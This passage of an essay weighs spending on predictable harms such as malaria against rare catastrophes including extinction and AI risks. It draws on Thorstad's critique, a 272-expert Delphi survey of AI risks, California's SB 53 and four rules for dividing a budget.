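If the programme helps only this century, the nets are better in both columns. In another of the study's models, where the biological risk is as high as 2% per century, the programme costs $250 or more per year of life when the total risk is 20%, which is much closer to the cost of the nets. The ranking can depend more on how long protection lasts than on how many people a virus could kill.

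Thorstad's final objection is to the assumption, made in many estimates, that the population will always be about as large as the Earth can support. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in many countries the number is below two. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if it settles at 1.66 worldwide, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. MacAskill's estimate, based on 500 million years at 10 billion people, is more than a million times as high.

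A forecast of birth rates over many centuries is hardly reliable either, and a population in space could be enormous. Thorstad therefore tests a model by Christian Tarsney in which people begin settling other stars within 1,000 years and spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a project to prevent extinction beats a global health programme of equal cost if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers spend 1,000 years developing each new planet before moving on, the risk has to be below about 0.15% per century.

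If earlier calculations left out three factors this important, they have probably left out others. Thorstad concludes that people may not know how valuable it is to prevent extinction. But a missing factor could also raise that value, as a fast-growing population of digital minds might. His criticisms give charities a reason to distrust precise estimates, and they remove the case for treating extinction as millions of times more urgent than everything else.

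### The case for predictable harms

A charity can find out whether its work on a predictable harm is succeeding. Christian Lengeler reviewed randomized trials of treated bed nets in 2004 and found that they reduced child deaths by about 17%. If mosquitoes become resistant to one insecticide, health workers can see cases rise and try another. By contrast, suppose a project halves a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of disaster. The chance of fifty years without a disaster rises only from 95% to 98%, so the record will probably look the same whether or not the project worked.

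People working on rare disasters can still measure some intermediate results. For example, a health agency can run exercises to see how many days its laboratories take to identify an unfamiliar virus. But exercises can't measure how many lives faster identification would save in the worst possible epidemic, so that part of the estimate remains guesswork.

Guesswork also makes bad programmes more likely to win funding. Suppose 20 proposals would each really cost $50,000 per life saved, but each has a 10% chance of having its cost underestimated by a factor of 100. There is then an 88% chance that at least one appears to cost only $500. An official who funds whichever looks cheapest will probably choose that one, and save a tenth as many lives as the nets would. James Smith and Robert Winkler call this effect the *optimizer's curse*. Officials can correct for it by trusting an estimate less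 when the evidence behind it is weak, which usually favours programmes against predictable harms. The curse doesn't justify ignoring uncertain programmes, since some may be as good as they look.

Other arguments for putting predictable harms first concern what people owe to one another. Thorstad lists several that he doesn't rely on himself, including the view that urgent duties to people alive now, such as repairing past injustices, come before improving the far future. Some philosophers also reject adding up small benefits to many people and would compare the claims of individuals instead. If one net in a thousand saves a life, each recipient's chance of dying falls by 1 in 1,000. The charity's other project lowers each person's chance of dying by one in a million, so the person who needs a net has a claim a thousand times as strong.

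That argument explains why it can seem wrong to let a child die of malaria for the sake of a barely noticeable gain in everyone's safety. But across eight billion people, those gains add up to 8,000 expected lives saved, compared with 2,000 for the nets. Someone who refuses to add them must accept more expected deaths, which is easier when the difference is fourfold than when it is a millionfold. Thorstad's corrections therefore strengthen the moral arguments too.

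Similar disagreements arise about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which collects arguments from optimists and pessimists about AI, includes the complaint that attention to human extinction crowds out more concrete harms. This could well be true of a single research fund or a short parliamentary debate. But governments pay for cancer research and road repairs in the same year, so spending more on one need not mean spending less on the other. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues more narrowly that, because many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk of this century, doubts about the arguments for that risk make work on poverty, health or climate change relatively more attractive.

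### When predictable harms make catastrophes more likely

So far the charity has had to choose between separate harms, but one programme can sometimes reduce both. Suppose that laboratories have 20 minor leaks a year. Each makes one worker ill and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting an epidemic that kills a million people. The leaks then cause 20 illnesses and 2,000 expected deaths a year. Safety equipment that prevents half of the leaks would save 1,000 lives a year in expectation. Its effect on the number of leaks is easy to measure, although its effect on epidemics isn't.

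Social harms can work in the same way. Repeated false stories about vaccines do limited damage in an ordinary year, but they may leave people unwilling to trust health officials in an epidemic. Criminals who profit steadily from computer fraud can spend the money on better tools, which somebody could later use against a power grid. These effects are much harder to estimate than leaks are to count, and some useful work, such as fencing swimming pools to protect children, does nothing to prevent a war. A charity therefore shouldn't assume that reducing any present harm also prevents disasters.

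Preventing small harms can make large ones worse. If firefighters put out every small forest fire, dead wood builds up and a later fire may be much bigger. A levee that stops ordinary floods can encourage people to build houses where a larger flood would destroy them.

Disasters far short of extinction can also greatly affect future generations. Thorstad cites Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who find that in standard population models, a war or famine in the coming decades could reduce the number of future lives by 1% to 10% as much as extinction would, or more. A programme against famine would then have some of the long-term value that longtermists usually attribute only to preventing extinction.

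### What 272 experts expected from AI

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks, from privacy violations to weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. In three rounds between September and November 2025, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for each risk within their expertise. The highest level, "catastrophic", could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a comparable social harm, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

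If governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks, 18 of the 24 have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, according to the experts' average estimates. With practical, cost-effective measures, five risks stay above 10% and all 24 stay at 5% or more. The table shows four of the risks:

| Risk | No further measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
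| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These answers make it hard to sort AI risks into a bounded class and an unbounded one. The experts gave fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy each at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even though all three already harm people every day, as road accidents do. They also thought that most of the 24 risks could plausibly cause either moderate or enormous harm. Fraud doesn't fit under a single label, because it includes both a bank's yearly losses from stolen card numbers, which may be predictable, and an attack that stopped payments across a continent, which would not be.

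The word "catastrophic" covers very different outcomes here. The threshold of $100 billion in losses is about 0.1% of what the world produces in a year. A predictable type of fraud that cost a steady $25 billion a year would pass it within five years. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it, partly because some yearly losses already exceeded that amount. They also acknowledge that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, though both death tolls count as catastrophic.

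The probabilities may be too high. Experts who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than others do, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these aren't directly comparable because they are for disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people. It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 risks as if they were independent, which would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, because the same events could cause several of them.

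Even if the probabilities are right, they don't determine what to do first. The study also ranks risks by average severity on a scale of 1 to 5, which can understate the largest losses. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 10,000 people, which puts it at level 4. Another has an even chance of killing two million people or nobody. The second risk averages only 3, although its expected death toll is 100 times as high.

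Saeri and colleagues also did not ask how much any measure would cost or how well it would work. Concentration of power is more likely to be catastrophic than competition between developers, with or without new measures. But the measures lower the chance of catastrophe from competition by about ten percentage points, compared with seven for concentration of power. If the measures cost the same for both risks, those against competition might deserve funding first. It therefore makes more sense to rank programmes by what they achieve than harms by class.

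### Four rules for dividing a budget

The most direct rule is to rank programmes by how much expected loss each extra dollar prevents, whatever kind of harm they address. Other rules give unbounded harms a separate budget, set a fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe, or give the worst harms absolute priority.

To compare the rules, suppose an official has $100 million for nets and for preventing a disaster that would kill eight billion people. As before, the first $10 million lowers the chance of disaster by one in a million, and each further $10 million achieves half as much as the last. The separate budgets are equal, and the fixed limit requires the risk to fall by at least 1.8 in a million, which takes $40 million. The last three columns show how many lives each plan saves in expectation if the estimated effect on the disaster is correct, ten times too high or ten times too low:

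| Rule | Spent on disaster | Spent on nets | Estimate correct | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $20 million | $80 million | 28,000 | 17,200 | 136,000 |
| Separate budgets | $50 million | $50 million | 25,500 | 11,550 | 165,000 |
| Fixed limit | $40 million | $60 million | 27,000 | 13,500 | 162,000 |
| Absolute priority | $100 million | none | 16,000 | 1,600 | 160,000 |

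Ranking by expected loss saves the most lives if the estimate is correct or too high, but the fewest if it is too low. The official can improve the result by including this uncertainty in the calculation. If all three possibilities are equally likely, the average effect is 3.7 times the original estimate, and the best plan is to spend $40 million on the disaster. Giving the disaster special weight changes the plan less. An official who counted its deaths double, out of risk aversion or fear of ruin, would spend only $10 million more on it than under the original plan.

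Common advice on managing risk can depart from this rule. Saeri and colleagues describe the international standard ISO 31000 as advising organizations to divide their efforts in proportion to expected harm. That could send most of the money to a problem nobody knows how to reduce. It is better to compare the changes people can make.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs predictable benefits against possible catastrophes in a single calculation. Science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also make new disasters possible. In the paper's preferred model, the benefits outweigh the dangers unless those disasters raise mortality by more than 0.12 percentage points. Forecasts imply a rise of 0.002 to 0.04 points, so the benefits are at least three times as large as the dangers. Concern for more distant descendants complicates the comparison, because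 they would inherit the benefits of science but would never exist if it led to extinction.

Separate budgets for rare disasters and predictable harms protect disaster programmes in years when nothing happens, and protect people with malaria from losing funding when speculative estimates change. They also let people act on several moral views without first agreeing how to weigh them against each other. But somebody has to choose each budget's share, and officials must decide which budget covers a hospital that treats ordinary influenza every winter and would treat victims of a deadly pandemic. Moving the hospital from one budget to the other could change its funding without changing how many lives it saves. Separate budgets are therefore a useful safeguard only if officials can move money between them when one programme is plainly better.

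Regulators already set fixed limits on how often large industrial accidents may happen. Saeri and colleagues argue that many such frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. MIT Sloan likewise describes the AI risks in the study as far above standard thresholds. A fixed limit is easier to enforce than a promise to weigh costs and benefits, especially when a company keeps the profits and the public bears the danger. It also makes sense when the cheapest ways to reduce a risk would only shift it to someone else.

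But the limit has to cover all companies together, because many small risks can add up to a large one. Once a company has met the limit, the limit also gives it no reason to make further improvements, even cheap ones. And if a regulator can't estimate the probability of harm, it can't tell whether anyone has met the limit.

Legislators can avoid part of that problem by defining how severe a harm must be and leaving its probability vague. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping someone make a biological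 weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

The law's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower than the one in the Delphi study, so an incident that killed 51 people could meet it and still be bounded. A low threshold is reasonable here because the law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which is far less burdensome than a ban. But the law counts only harm from a single incident, which excludes harms that build up gradually. A thousand unrelated frauds that each cost $2 million would together cost twice the law's financial threshold but wouldn't count as a catastrophe.

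**Absolute priority.** Bostrom suggests maximizing the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, a principle he calls *maxipok*. Applied strictly, it would forbid spending any money on mosquito nets while that money could still lower the risk of extinction at all. In the table's example, the last $10 million spent on extinction risk would save about 16 lives in expectation, at $640,000 each, when spending it on nets could have saved 2,000 people from malaria. The strict rule would also require officials to act recklessly. Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and accepts that people have moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe.
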